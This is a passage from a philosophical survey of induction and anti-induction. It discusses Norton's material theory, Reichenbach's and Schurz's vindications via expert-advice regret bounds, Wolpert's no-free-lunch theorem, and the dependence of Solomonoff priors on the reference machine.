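De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, defends subjectivism while agreeing that it amounts to scepticism. On this view, nobody is ever justified in being confident, rather than doubtful, that the next loaf of bread will nourish them. De Canson thinks this sounds absurd because most Bayesians, following Ramsey, judge beliefs by how well things turn out for the people who hold them. If we instead judge beliefs by whether a person's means of finding things out support one opinion over another, neither opinion about the next loaf is favoured, because everything the person has observed is compatible with either result.

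De Canson also denies that the time before any evidence is special. Philosophers sometimes imagine a "superbaby", a perfect reasoner who has not yet observed anything, and ask what it should believe. Conditionalisation connects a person's beliefs at every time, so justifying them at one time would justify them at all the others. Explaining why the superbaby should expect patterns to continue is as hard as explaining why we should.

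Schwarz and de Canson therefore agree about which claims follow from which. Schwarz is surer that anti-induction is irrational than of any theory that implies otherwise, while de Canson is willing to give up that judgement. I find Schwarz's starting point more plausible, since it is hard to believe that someone who expects the sun to explode tonight is reasoning as well as everyone else. But being sure that some norm forbids anti-induction doesn't tell us what the norm is, and the attempts to derive one from indifference or sampling have failed.

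### Norton's local facts

Everyone discussed so far has looked for a general rule or prior. Norton thinks this is the mistake, and that there are no universal rules of induction to justify. According to his "material theory", particular facts license particular inferences.

Marie Curie prepared a single sample of radium chloride and inferred that all samples would form crystals of the same kind. The rule "one A was B, so all As are B" is unreliable, but her inference was good because nineteenth-century chemists had discovered facts about crystalline substances that made one sample enough. Similarly, Galileo could work out the heights of mountains on the moon from their shadows because light travels in straight lines there, as it does on earth. His inference did not depend on arguments from analogy being reliable in general.

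Norton's theory gives a sensible account of the urns, where the correct forecast depends on what we know about how someone fills and empties them. Without such facts, Norton would say that no forecast is justified and that any number we calculate reflects only the method we used. He quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who took a similar view of Occam's razor: "Appeal to simplicity is a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory." If so, neither an Occamian nor an anti-Occamian prior is right in general.

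An obvious objection is that the licensing facts need support too. Curie relied on a generalisation about crystals, which someone had to infer from observations with the help of further facts, and those facts needed support in turn. In 2010 John Worrall argued that this chain of support has to end somewhere. If it ends at particular observations, then someone must have generalised from them without any fact to license the inference, which raises Hume's problem again.

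Norton answers that the objection relies on a picture of science as a tower, in which each layer rests only on the layer below. He thinks an arch is a better comparison. Builders hold the stones up with a wooden frame until all of them are in place, then remove the frame because the stones support each other. Scientists similarly begin by assuming a general fact that would license the inference they want, and they must later find independent support for that assumption.

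Ptolemy's followers calculated the planets' distances by assuming that the spheres carrying them were packed as closely as possible. Nobody ever found independent support for this assumption, so the inferences failed. Copernicus's assumption that the planets go round the sun also gave distances, and Newton's mechanics later supported it. Norton considers it harmless when parts of a mature science support each other in a circle, as historical and radioactive dating do.

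Critics have asked for assurance that this is true of science as a whole. In a 2026 reply, Norton says that there is no single proof. He compares science to an enormous building by many designers, which we can declare sound only after inspecting every part. He adds that any scientist who found an unsupported part could become famous by replacing it, so the long stability of mature sciences is powerful evidence that they have no such parts.

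An anti-inductive reasoner would not be impressed by that stability, and could also build a rival system by adding "until the end of this year, and the opposite afterwards" to every general claim in current science. The dated claims about crystals, light and energy support one another just as the ordinary ones do, and they fit every observation so far. Norton argues that when two systems compete, new evidence will favour one of them, which then becomes better at supporting further inferences, until its rival collapses. That seems a fair description of how scientific disputes have ended, but nothing observed before the end of the year can favour either of these two systems.

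Norton could reply that no scientist has ever had to deal with such a rival, and that nothing we know supports the date. Believers in the dated system would say that nothing *they* know supports leaving it out. Norton's theory explains why Curie did not need a universal rule, and why it may be pointless to look for one correct prior for a mind that knows nothing. But it does not settle the disagreement between someone who accepts current science and someone who accepts the dated copy, because each can appeal to a full set of local facts.

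## Arguments that induction is the best method available

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, accepted Hume's conclusion that we cannot show that induction will work, or even that it probably will. In the 1930s he tried to prove something weaker, that induction will succeed if any method can. Henderson reports that Reichenbach compared our position to that of a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could, which would be a good enough reason to operate.

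### Reichenbach's vindication

Reichenbach thought that the aim of induction is to find long-run frequencies, and he defended the straight rule, which uses the observed frequency as its estimate. Suppose the proportion of reds in an endless series of draws approaches some limit. By the definition of a limit, for any margin of error there is a draw after which the observed proportion, and so the straight rule's estimate, stays within that margin of the limit. If the proportion doesn't approach a limit, there is none for any method to find. The straight rule therefore finds the limit if any method does.

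A reasoner who stays anti-inductive forever cannot use this argument. Salmon's counter-inductive rule estimates the long-run frequency as 1 minus the observed frequency, so if the observed proportion of reds approaches 0.9, the estimate approaches 0.1. The estimate converges to the true limit only when that limit is 1/2.

But someone who uses the counter-inductive rule for the first billion draws and the straight rule afterwards will also find any limit that exists. So will someone who adds to the straight rule any correction that eventually shrinks to zero. Infinitely many rules therefore pass Reichenbach's test, and between them they allow any estimate today. Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is easier to handle and carries the smallest risk. But ease of use is not evidence of accuracy, and a sceptic will ask why the straight rule should be less risky over the next hundred draws.

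Finding limits is also too narrow an aim. Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that a sequence can be perfectly predictable without having a limiting frequency. Suppose the balls come in blocks of one red, two whites, four reds, eight whites and so on. The proportion of reds swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, but anyone who notices the doubling can predict every ball, as could a clairvoyant, if one existed.

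Reichenbach replied that if the clairvoyant's predictions kept coming true, an inductive reasoner would start to trust her because of her high frequency of success. However, he never worked out what the reasoner should do when induction about the balls and induction about the clairvoyant disagree. The same conflict between levels arose with the alternating screen.

### Prediction with expert advice

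Computer scientists have since worked out how to combine rival predictions, in a field called prediction with expert advice. An "expert" is anything that makes forecasts, such as a statistical rule, an astrologer or a clairvoyant. In each round, every expert gives a probability that the next ball is red. The learner hears these forecasts and then makes their own. After the draw, the learner and the experts are scored.

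The learner's *regret* against an expert is the learner's total loss minus that expert's total loss on the same sequence. The learner aims for low regret against every expert, including whichever turns out to be best, on every possible sequence. The theory requires no assumptions about where the sequence comes from.

Copying whichever expert has done best so far can fail badly. Suppose the learner has to say "red" or "white" outright, and the two experts are "always red" and "always white". An adversary who knows the learner's strategy can always produce the other colour, so the learner is wrong every time, even though one of the two experts must be right at least half the time.

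The remedy is to forecast a weighted average. Give expert i an initial weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and update the weights by Bayes' rule. Let Pᵢ(x) be the probability that expert i gives to a whole sequence x, which is the product of the expert's forecasts for what happened in each round. The mixture gives the sequence probability

M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

None of the terms is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any one of them, wᵢPᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns these probabilities into total log losses:

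loss of mixture ≤ loss of expert i + log₂(1/wᵢ)

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, also gives this proof for infinitely many experts. On every sequence, the mixture's regret against any expert is at most minus the logarithm of that expert's initial weight.

Now let the experts be Laplace's rule and the inverted rule, each with a weight of 1/2. The mixture can never lose more than one bit to the better of the two, whatever the world does. Here are the total losses over a hundred draws, in bits:

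| Sequence | Laplace's rule | Inverted rule | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All red | 6.7 | 531.4 | 7.7 |
| Red and white alternate | 103.0 | 97.3 | 98.3 |

After one red, Laplace's rule gives another red a probability of 2/3 and the inverted rule gives it 1/3, so the mixture gives it 1/2. If the second ball is red, Laplace's rule has twice the weight of the inverted rule, and the mixture gives a third red a probability of 7/12. After a hundred reds, the mixture gives another red almost exactly the same probability as Laplace's rule, 99%.

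This bound holds even on sequences that the learner thought impossible, whereas a coherent reasoner's confidence in their own prior concerns only what they expect to happen. But the bound only compares the learner with the experts. On the alternating sequence, both rules and their mixture do about as badly as tossing a coin, even though the colours are easy to predict.

### When losses are bounded

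Log loss has no upper limit, because a forecaster can give a probability near zero to something that then happens. A similar method works for losses of at most 1 per round, such as absolute error. It gives each expert a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is a "learning rate" that controls how quickly the weights change. With log loss in natural logarithms, η = 1 and equal starting weights, this method is the same as Bayes' rule.

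If there are K experts and the learner knows that there will be n rounds, their regret is at most

(ln K)/η + ηn/8

The first term is large when η is small, because the learner is slow to drop bad experts, and the second is large when η is large, because the learner overreacts to recent results. The best η makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then √(n ln K / 2). For two experts over 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, each term is about 9.3 and the regret is at most 18.6, or less than 0.02 per round.

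No method can guarantee much less regret. Suppose a fair coin decides the colours, and the experts are "always red" and "always white". Every learner loses 500 on average over 1,000 rounds. But the number of reds typically differs from 500, so the better of the two experts loses only about 487.4 on average. Any learner therefore has an average regret of about 12.6, and must have at least that much on some sequence.

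### Schurz's two steps

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these theorems to repair Reichenbach's argument. His *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023) distinguishes induction about methods (meta-induction) from induction about events, which he calls *object-induction*.

The argument starts from a mathematical result that, in the long run, the right kind of meta-induction does at least as well as the best *accessible* method, meaning one whose predictions and track record the person can consult. Its short-run regret, or how far it falls behind that method, is also bounded. Schurz's version doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance, so its bound is weaker, at about 37.5 for two methods over 1,000 rounds. If a clairvoyant could foresee the colours, a meta-inductive reasoner with access to her predictions would soon follow her. If the world is so chaotic that every method fails, meta-induction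 fails too, but it still does about as well as any other accessible method.

Schurz then appeals to the fact that object-inductive methods have predicted events better than astrology, divination and other non-inductive methods, which is why meta-induction now favours object-induction. Schurz argues that this is not circular, because the mathematical justification for relying on track records does not itself use any track record.

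The regret bound has no anti-inductive version, unlike Black's self-supporting argument, Skyrms's levels and the proof that every coherent reasoner expects their own prior to do best. Suppose an anti-inductive reasoner has two experts, "always red" and "always white", and gives more weight to whichever has done worse. If the balls are all red, the reasoner puts more and more weight on "always white", and their regret keeps growing.

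### From meta-induction to science

Most critics have concentrated on the mathematical step, as Bakshi (2025) notes, but *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* raises problems for the empirical one. Getting from a good track record to a reason for trusting science involves several difficulties.

Sterkenburg observes that the method with the highest weight might not determine the forecast. If science has 10% of the weight and each of a hundred rivals has 0.9%, the rivals together have 90% and can override science's forecast. Schurz therefore needs science to have done so much better than its rivals that it has nearly all the weight. That may be true, but it is a much stronger claim than that science has the best record.

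Sterkenburg also objects that the argument justifies following science only for now. If horoscopes began to predict better than science, meta-induction would eventually switch to them. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, replies that this is true of every justification from experience, including the evidence for any scientific theory. This seems right, and nobody should want an argument for trusting science whatever happened.

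Schurz gives more weight to the worry that the argument covers only the next event. He proposes having methods compete at forecasting events further ahead, and at "predicting" past events that nobody used in designing the methods. If the combined forecasts from many such contests are roughly exchangeable, he thinks we can justifiably apply them to the distant future. He concedes that laws that are supposed to hold forever need principles beyond meta-induction.

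The problem of "red until tomorrow" also arises for methods. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji considers a method that predicts inductively up to now and anti-inductively from the next draw, so it has the same track record as induction. If these are the only two methods in the pool and they start with equal weights, the mixture gives each colour a probability of about 1/2 on the next draw, however many reds there have been. This is consistent with the regret bound, since the mistake adds only about one bit to the mixture's loss.

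Shogenji suggested also including a method for each of the other possible switch dates, since nearly all of these methods agree with induction about the next ball. Schurz answers that this works only if each method switches once. If methods can switch any number of times, equal numbers of them predict red and white for the next ball.

Schurz prefers to keep records only for ordinary "base" methods. A version of meta-induction can then do almost as well as any method that switches between them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. But this doesn't explain why ordinary induction should be a base method, since a believer in "grue" would start with the switching methods instead. Elsewhere, Schurz has assumed that events come described in "qualitative" terms, which Sterkenburg calls a weak response to Goodman.

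### Pools that grow

With equal weights, the log-loss penalty for having K experts is log₂ K bits, which is about 10 bits for a thousand experts and 20 for a million. Even large pools therefore add little loss.

In an infinite pool, the weights can't all be equal. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the learner is guaranteed to lose at most n bits more than the nth expert. This bound is finite for every expert, but no single bound covers them all. The learner therefore has to decide in advance which experts get the smaller bounds, which is again the problem of choosing a prior. The problem affects even the universal mixture of all computable forecasters, which, by an argument of Hilary Putnam's, is not itself computable.

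In a 2019 sequel, Sterkenburg argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool of methods. The pool can expand because people can always think of new methods. Schurz replies that human beings can only track finitely many methods, and that his optimality theorem still holds if the pool grows without limit, provided that it grows more slowly than exponentially. He also has a result for infinite pools, but it applies to reasoners with infinite cognitive resources.

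To see why exponential growth is too fast, suppose each possible sequence of n balls has its own expert, who is certain of that sequence. One of these 2ⁿ experts will be right about every ball, but the penalty for having so many is n bits, the same loss as forecasting 1/2 every time. The equal mixture of these experts is the neutral prior, so the learner gains nothing from having a perfect expert in the pool.

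### The no-free-lunch theorem

A famous result that seems to contradict Schurz uses the same uniform average over sequences. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, considers a learner who sees the values of an unknown function at some inputs and has to predict its values at others. There are finitely many inputs and outputs, and only predictions about unseen inputs count. The loss has to be "homogeneous", for example 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The theorem is that the total probability of any particular loss, summed over all possible functions, is the same for every learning method.

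To illustrate the proof, suppose someone has seen n balls, each red or white, and has to name the colour of the next one. For every complete sequence in which the next ball is red, exactly one other sequence differs only in that the next ball is white. The person has seen the same n balls in both cases, so their method gives the same answer, which is right in one sequence and wrong in the other. Averaged over all sequences, induction, anti-induction and guessing are each right half the time.

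This average gives every sequence of N balls the same weight, 1/2ᴺ, which is also its probability under the neutral prior. So, by the theorem, someone with the neutral prior should expect all methods of naming the next colour to do equally well. With log loss, which is not homogeneous, forecasting 1/2 does best on average. Laplace's rule and the inverted rule still tie, because the inverted rule gives red a probability of 1 − p whenever Laplace's rule gives it p.

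### Schurz against Wolpert

In his 2019 book, Schurz objected that the theorem depends on the neutral prior, under which nobody can learn from experience. Wolpert answered that the theorem is a tool for comparing methods and doesn't assume that any prior is correct. He also gave a version that averages over all possible priors instead of all functions. In this version, a method that does better than another on some set of priors must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

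Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that averaging uniformly over priors gives the neutral prior again. This is correct, because the average treats all sequences alike and so gives them equal probability. The average has to cover every way of distributing probability over whole sequences. Schurz's own illustration averages over the chance of red on a single draw, and if that chance stayed the same over several draws, the average would be Laplace's prior. But Wolpert is right that a defender of induction can't only say that the world is not uniform. The inverted rule isn't uniform either, so the defender has to say which departure from uniformity to expect.

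Wolpert's theorem and the regret bound are both true because the theorem is about a method's average loss over all sequences, while the bound limits how much more it loses than the best expert on any one sequence. The earlier example of "always red" and "always white" shows the difference, with loss measured as absolute error over 1,000 balls. Every method loses 500 on average over all sequences, but "always red" can lose anything from 0 to 1,000 on a particular one. The mixture loses at most 18.6 more than the better expert, which is wrong at most 500 times, so it never loses more than 518.6. If the balls are all red, it loses at most 18.6. Its average is still 500 because it loses slightly more than 500 on many disordered sequences.

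Wolpert calls such results "head-to-head" comparisons, since they compare two methods on the same sequence before any averaging. He says that under standard Bayesian decision theory, they give no reason to prefer one method to another. Schurz thinks they do give a reason, because meta-induction does well in orderly worlds and avoids disaster in others. He adds that the neutral prior gives probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction has a lasting advantage over the methods it beats. This set is uncountable, and he says it contains the only sequences on which intelligent prediction can succeed.

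They also disagree about an anti-inductive method that Wolpert calls "anti-cross-validation". Cross-validation tests several learning methods on held-out data and chooses the best, while anti-cross-validation chooses the worst. Wolpert shows that for some priors, anti-cross-validation beats random guessing and cross-validation does worse than guessing. He concludes that no method is guaranteed to succeed whenever some method does.

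Schurz accepts the example but says that it doesn't affect his theorem, because the meta-inductive reasoner in it has no access to the rival's predictions. With access, the reasoner would eventually do about as well as the rival. This is a good defence of the theorem, but it shows that Schurz's method is guaranteed to succeed only when an accessible method does, whereas Reichenbach wanted one that would succeed if *any* method could.

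### What an anti-inductive reasoner has to reject

A coherent reasoner cannot reject the regret bound, because it follows from the probability axioms. An anti-inductive reasoner also cannot easily exclude induction from the pool, because using Laplace's rule only requires counting. The reasoner could give the rule a tiny initial weight, but even a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ limits the mixture's total regret against it to about 332 bits.

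Someone certain that the inverted rule is right can still decide that the guarantee isn't worth having, because they expect their rule to do better than any mixture. Adding Laplace's rule would increase their loss by at most one bit, and would save them about 524 bits if the next hundred balls were all red. But if they care only about their expected loss, they have no reason to add it. They therefore have to reject the idea that a method should protect them in worlds they don't expect.

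The reasoner could also accept the guarantee but count only future losses. After a hundred reds, the equal mixture has nearly all its weight on Laplace's rule, and the bound on the mixture's future regret against the inverted rule is about 525 bits. If the reasoner resets the weights to 1/2 each, their future regret against either rule is at most one bit. A reasoner who wants to minimize worst-case future regret therefore seems to have reason to ignore the track record that Schurz relies on. This is a serious gap in the argument, because Hume's question was about the future.

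However, the reasoner can't keep doing this without giving up the guarantee. If they reset the weights before every draw, the two rules cancel out and they always forecast 1/2. If the next thousand balls are also red, they lose 1,000 bits, compared with about 3.4 for Laplace's rule. To keep resisting, they have to disregard the past anew each day and reject the aim of keeping their total regret low over all those days.

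## Universal priors and the choice of a reference machine

The regret bound compares a learner only with the experts in the pool, so a natural next step is to include every expert that a computer could run. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a prior that amounts to this. It can learn any pattern that a program can generate, and its admirers think it answers Hume's problem of induction. But defining it requires choosing a computer, called the *reference machine*, and some choices make its early forecasts thoroughly anti-inductive.

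### Coin tosses as programs

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, including one that imitates another computer. Solomonoff's theory uses a kind that reads its input one bit at a time and can't erase what it has printed. Suppose the input comes from tossing a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The machine will usually print nothing of interest, but occasionally the tosses happen to spell out a program that prints an orderly sequence. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it as

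M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits and the sum covers every program whose output begins with x, leaving out programs with superfluous bits at the end. A program of length l has weight 2⁻ˡ because that is the chance that l coin tosses all come out as the program requires.

To see how this favours simple continuations, suppose the data so far are ten 0s. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares two toy Python programs. Printing 0s for ever takes two short lines, while printing ten 0s and then 1s for ever takes a counter and a second loop. If the first program is 20 bits long and the second is 30, the first gets 1,024 times the weight of the second. If we count only these two programs, the probability that the next digit is 0 is about 99.9%.

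We can also describe the Solomonoff prior as a mixture of all computable ways of assigning probabilities to sequences. The mixture includes both Laplace's rule and the inverted rule, which matches the urn that gains a ball of the other colour after each draw.

Some programs print a few digits and then stop printing, so the probabilities of "x then 0" and "x then 1" can add up to less than the probability of x. This makes the prior incoherent, strictly speaking, but rescaling its forecasts makes it coherent.

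### What the prior guarantees

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If an infinite sequence has a complexity of k bits, the Solomonoff prior gives every initial segment of it a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. The predictor's total log loss therefore never exceeds k bits, and it gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability of 1/2 or less at most k times. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the result as a limit on the number of wrong predictions, and it holds for any universal machine.

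Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give a companion result in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. The amounts by which the forecasts fall short of certainty about the digit that comes next add up to at most k times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 14 when k is 20. Because this total is finite over infinitely many forecasts, the shortfalls shrink to zero, and the predictor becomes practically certain of each next digit. If a computable chance process produces the data instead, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the forecasts converge to the true chances with probability 1.

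Unlike Laplace's prior, a universal prior gives "red for ever" a positive probability, so a long run of reds can make the law itself probable. This removes the difficulty Broad found in Laplace's programme.

After n reds in a row, the predictor gives white a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. A round number has a short description, so "red for a million draws, then white" has a shorter program than "red for 982,093 draws, then white". The predictor therefore gives white a higher probability after a million reds than after 982,093, which is odd. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this on the grounds that both probabilities are tiny, that simple numbers do turn up often in nature and technology, and that the differences would average out for someone who has lost count of the ravens they have seen. Still, the predictor slightly resembles the person who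 expects a white raven after exactly 100 black ones.

### The case that it answers Hume

Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that Solomonoff solved the problem of how to reason inductively in much the same sense that classical logic solves how to reason deductively. They answer Hume's point about uniformity with a bound on future errors. Apart from some smaller terms, this bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the true process *given* the data so far.

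Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a picture that takes about a million bits to describe, repeated over and over. Before any data, the bound allows about a million errors. Once the predictor has seen the picture, the rest of the sequence needs only the instruction "repeat that", so the bound allows very few more errors. If the future is quite unlike the past, the past doesn't shorten the description of the future, and the bound stays near a million. They say that the bound accounts for uniformity rather than assuming it.

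This is an accurate account of the theorem, but Hume wanted a reason to expect the future to be one of the easy cases. The theorem gives the number of errors to expect in each case but doesn't identify which case we are in. The comparison with logic has the same limit, since logic doesn't supply premises, and Howson would say that the choice of prior is a premise. Hutter is more cautious in *Open Problems*, calling the theory a promising solution whose arguments probably won't yet convince the scientific world. Hutter lists grue among the problems that need more work.

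The guarantee also seems to assume that the world is computable. Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) distinguishes two meanings of "universal". A universally *reliable* method does well whatever process generates the data, while a universally *optimal* one does nearly as well as any other method, whatever the data. The Solomonoff prior is reliable only for computable processes, and the statistician Mark Schervish joked that nature may not share statisticians' computational limits. Optimality looks like the better aim, because people who design prediction methods do have those limits. On any sequence, the mixture's regret against each computable predictor has a finite bound. The mixture would therefore be what Reichenbach wanted, a method that succeeds if any usable method does, provided that it is itself usable.

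### Putnam's diagonal argument

It isn't. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, arguing against Carnap's inductive logic, proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

The proof builds a sequence to defeat any given predictor. Start with 0. From then on, work out the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, and write 1 if it is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Here is the result for Laplace's rule:

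| Digits so far | none | 0 | 01 | 010 | 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Next digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability given to that digit | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

Although the pattern in 010101… is obvious, Laplace's rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2, however many digits precede it.

The same recipe applied to the inverted rule produces the constant sequence 000000…, which defeats the rule because after each 0 it makes a 1 more probable. Combining the two rules doesn't help, because a sequence beginning 00100101 defeats an equal mixture, and another sequence would defeat a mixture of more rules.

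For any predictor of binary digits, there is a sequence in which the predictor gives each digit a probability of at most 1/2. It therefore gives the first n digits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. If a program can calculate the predictor's forecasts, a slightly longer program can print this sequence, so every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence.

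The Solomonoff prior learns all of them, so no program can calculate its forecasts. To approximate M(x), someone could run all programs in parallel and add 2⁻ˡ whenever a program of length l prints x. The running total climbs towards M(x), but at any point some programs will have printed nothing, and no general method can determine which of them eventually will. This is a form of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve, so nobody can know how much weight remains to be added. A forecast is the ratio of two such totals, so it can move up or down as the calculation goes on.

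### An environment that always does the opposite

Putnam's recipe still defines a sequence when the predictor is uncomputable. Applied to the Solomonoff predictor, it gives an environment that produces, at each step, the digit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. This is the most thorough kind of anti-inductive world, because it breaks any computable pattern that the predictor has begun to extrapolate, whereas the inverted rule only assigns a lower probability to the more frequent colour.

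The environment can be described in one English sentence, but that does not give it the high weight in the Solomonoff prior that would let the predictor learn it quickly. The sentence defines the environment's sequence precisely, but the prior gives weight to programs, and no program can produce this sequence because it would have to compute the predictor's forecasts, which are uncomputable.

The resulting sequence is random in the sense used in algorithmic information theory, and has no order that we could recognise. The prior gives its first n digits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, but a program shorter than n bits that printed them would by itself contribute more than that. So no such program exists, and the sequence has no description much shorter than itself.

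The harm the environment can do is also limited. The mixture includes a forecaster that always assigns probability 1/2 and so loses exactly one bit per draw. The Solomonoff predictor loses at least one bit per draw here, but its total loss can exceed that forecaster's by only a fixed amount. Its forecasts must therefore approach 1/2, after which the environment can contradict only a slight preference for one outcome.

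Someone who believed they lived in this world would expect every successful computable theory to fail its next test, but could never calculate what would happen instead. If the world is in fact orderly, the belief doesn't last, because it implies one particular sequence and the first wrong digit refutes it.

A stronger predictor could learn the sequence. A computer with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will halt, can compute the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts as precisely as desired. The opponent is then a short program for this computer, and a mixture of all programs that use the oracle will learn it. But that mixture has an opponent of its own, which takes a stronger oracle to run. Sterkenburg points out that the diagonal argument works at every level of this hierarchy, so an anti-inductive environment one level up can always defeat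 the predictor.

### Changing the machine

Program lengths depend on the machine, just as description lengths depend on the language. If a c-bit prefix makes machine A simulate machine B, then A's prior gives any string at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that B's prior does. A predictor that uses A's prior therefore loses at most c bits more than one that uses B's.

The amount c can be any size, though advocates often treat it as harmless because it doesn't grow with the data. For example, a machine can be built to favour the inverted rule. If the first input bit is 0, it uses the remaining bits to simulate the urn that gains a ball of the other colour. If the input begins with a thousand 1s, it runs whatever follows as a program for an ordinary machine. On any other input it prints nothing. This machine can run every program, so it is universal, and its prior is a Solomonoff prior. But the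 inverted rule has weight 1/2, while everything else shares a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Suppose that every ball is red, and that "red for ever" takes 20 bits on the ordinary machine and therefore 1,020 on this one. If we count only that program and the inverted rule, the predictor gives another red a probability of about 1% after 100 reds and 1.3% after 168. The probability jumps to 57% after 169 reds and to over 99% after 170. Over the endless sequence, this predictor loses about 1,020 bits, while the ordinary machine's predictor loses at most 20.

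A longer prefix would further delay the change in the predictor's forecasts. Another machine could have a short code for "red for a billion draws, then white", and its predictor would confidently forecast red for a billion draws and then switch to white, which would be a mistake if the draws stayed red. Every Solomonoff prior eventually learns computable patterns, but no property shared by all these priors prevents anti-induction before then.

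Sterkenburg explains why this is compatible with the usual claim that the choice of machine hardly matters. For any two fixed machines, the difference between a sequence's complexities on them becomes negligible *per digit* as the sequence gets longer. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference "can be literally anything". Forecasters are in the second position, because they have finite data and still have to choose a machine.

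Rathmanner and Hutter call such machines a philosophical nuisance that arises only in specially designed, pathological cases. A machine on which some complex string has a tiny program would need that string built into its hardware, so its designer would have to know the string in advance. They also suggest giving the predictor all existing scientific knowledge before it makes any predictions. With so much data, they argue, the choice of machine makes little difference to its later predictions.

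This reply works well against the machine with the 1,000-bit prefix. Human records contain far more than a thousand bits of evidence for order, and a predictor given those records would have stopped using the inverted rule long ago. The reply does not work against a machine with a short code for "the present laws until the end of this year, and different ones afterwards". As with "red until tomorrow", no evidence from before the change can favour the ordinary laws over that hypothesis.

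### Does simplicity do the work?

Supporters often present the Solomonoff prior as a justification of Occam's razor. Rathmanner and Hutter argue for this from the principle of indifference. They treat all programs of a given length as equally probable, and padding then gives the simple ones most of the weight, as in the earlier count of 100-bit programs. The preference for simplicity seems to follow without assuming any preference.

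Sterkenburg argues that this depends on how we choose to write the prior down. The argument uses a theorem that the same family of priors can be defined in several ways. Feeding the machine bits from almost any computable random source, instead of a fair coin, gives exactly the same family. So does listing all the components of the mixture and giving them any computable weights that are positive and sum to at most 1.

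An anti-Occamian prior might have weights that rise with complexity for the first million hypotheses and then fall. These weights are computable and positive, so applying them to the components of the mixture gives the Solomonoff prior of some machine. This prior has the same guarantee of learning every computable sequence as one that prefers simplicity throughout.

The guarantee comes from *dominance*, which means that the mixture gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that each component gives it. Any mixture that gives every component positive weight has this property. Sterkenburg concludes that if the theory has a lesson about good prediction, it is to cover as many hypotheses as possible, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

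A defender can correctly say that the weights affect how fast a predictor learns, because one that starts with more weight on simple patterns makes fewer mistakes when the world is simple. But the theorem doesn't establish that the world is simple, or on which machine it would count as simple.

Sterkenburg concludes more generally that there is no universal prediction method. Such a method would have to learn every computable pattern and also be something people could carry out, and Putnam showed that these requirements conflict. The Solomonoff predictor, which some people see as the best compromise because we can approximate its forecasts, does not resolve this conflict. To use an approximation, someone must decide when to stop calculating. If they follow a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, which cannot learn every computable pattern, and without such a rule, people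 could not carry out the method.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff priors have two main complaints, that the prior depends on the choice of machine and that it is uncomputable. Advocates' standard reply to the first is that the forecasts of different Solomonoff priors *converge* as data come in. Each prior gives positive probability to everything that the others do, so a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that this convergence happens with probability 1. Their standard reply to the second is that the prior has computable *approximations*, such as those that ignore programs that are too long or take too much time. Neth argues that nobody can rely on both replies at once.

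The approximations need not converge. By Putnam's argument, each of them gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and these sequences can differ between approximations. For example, suppose that one person uses the troublesome machine above and ignores programs longer than 500 bits, while another uses the ordinary machine with the same limit. The first person never reaches the thousand 1s and is left with only the inverted rule. The second keeps "red for ever". If every ball is red, the first person becomes ever surer that the next will be white, and the second that it will be red. Neth cites a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart that generalizes this possibility. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, a person who holds the first prior must give some probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement.

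We could make the approximations converge by restricting them to ones that rule out the same computable patterns in advance, but a universal prior was supposed to avoid ruling out any.

Neth also considers someone who says that the Solomonoff prior represents their real beliefs and that they use the approximation only to calculate. This would escape the dilemma if anyone could hold an uncomputable prior. Neth doubts that anyone can, because any physical reasoner, human or artificial, seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. The answer depends on what it takes to have a prior, which Neth leaves open, but the burden of proof seems to fall on the person who claims to have beliefs that their brain could not compute.

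Solomonoff called the prior a "gold standard" for induction systems. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess, which no computer can fully work out but strong programs approximate. They also mention quantum electrodynamics, which in principle predicts all of chemistry, though chemists use rougher methods instead.

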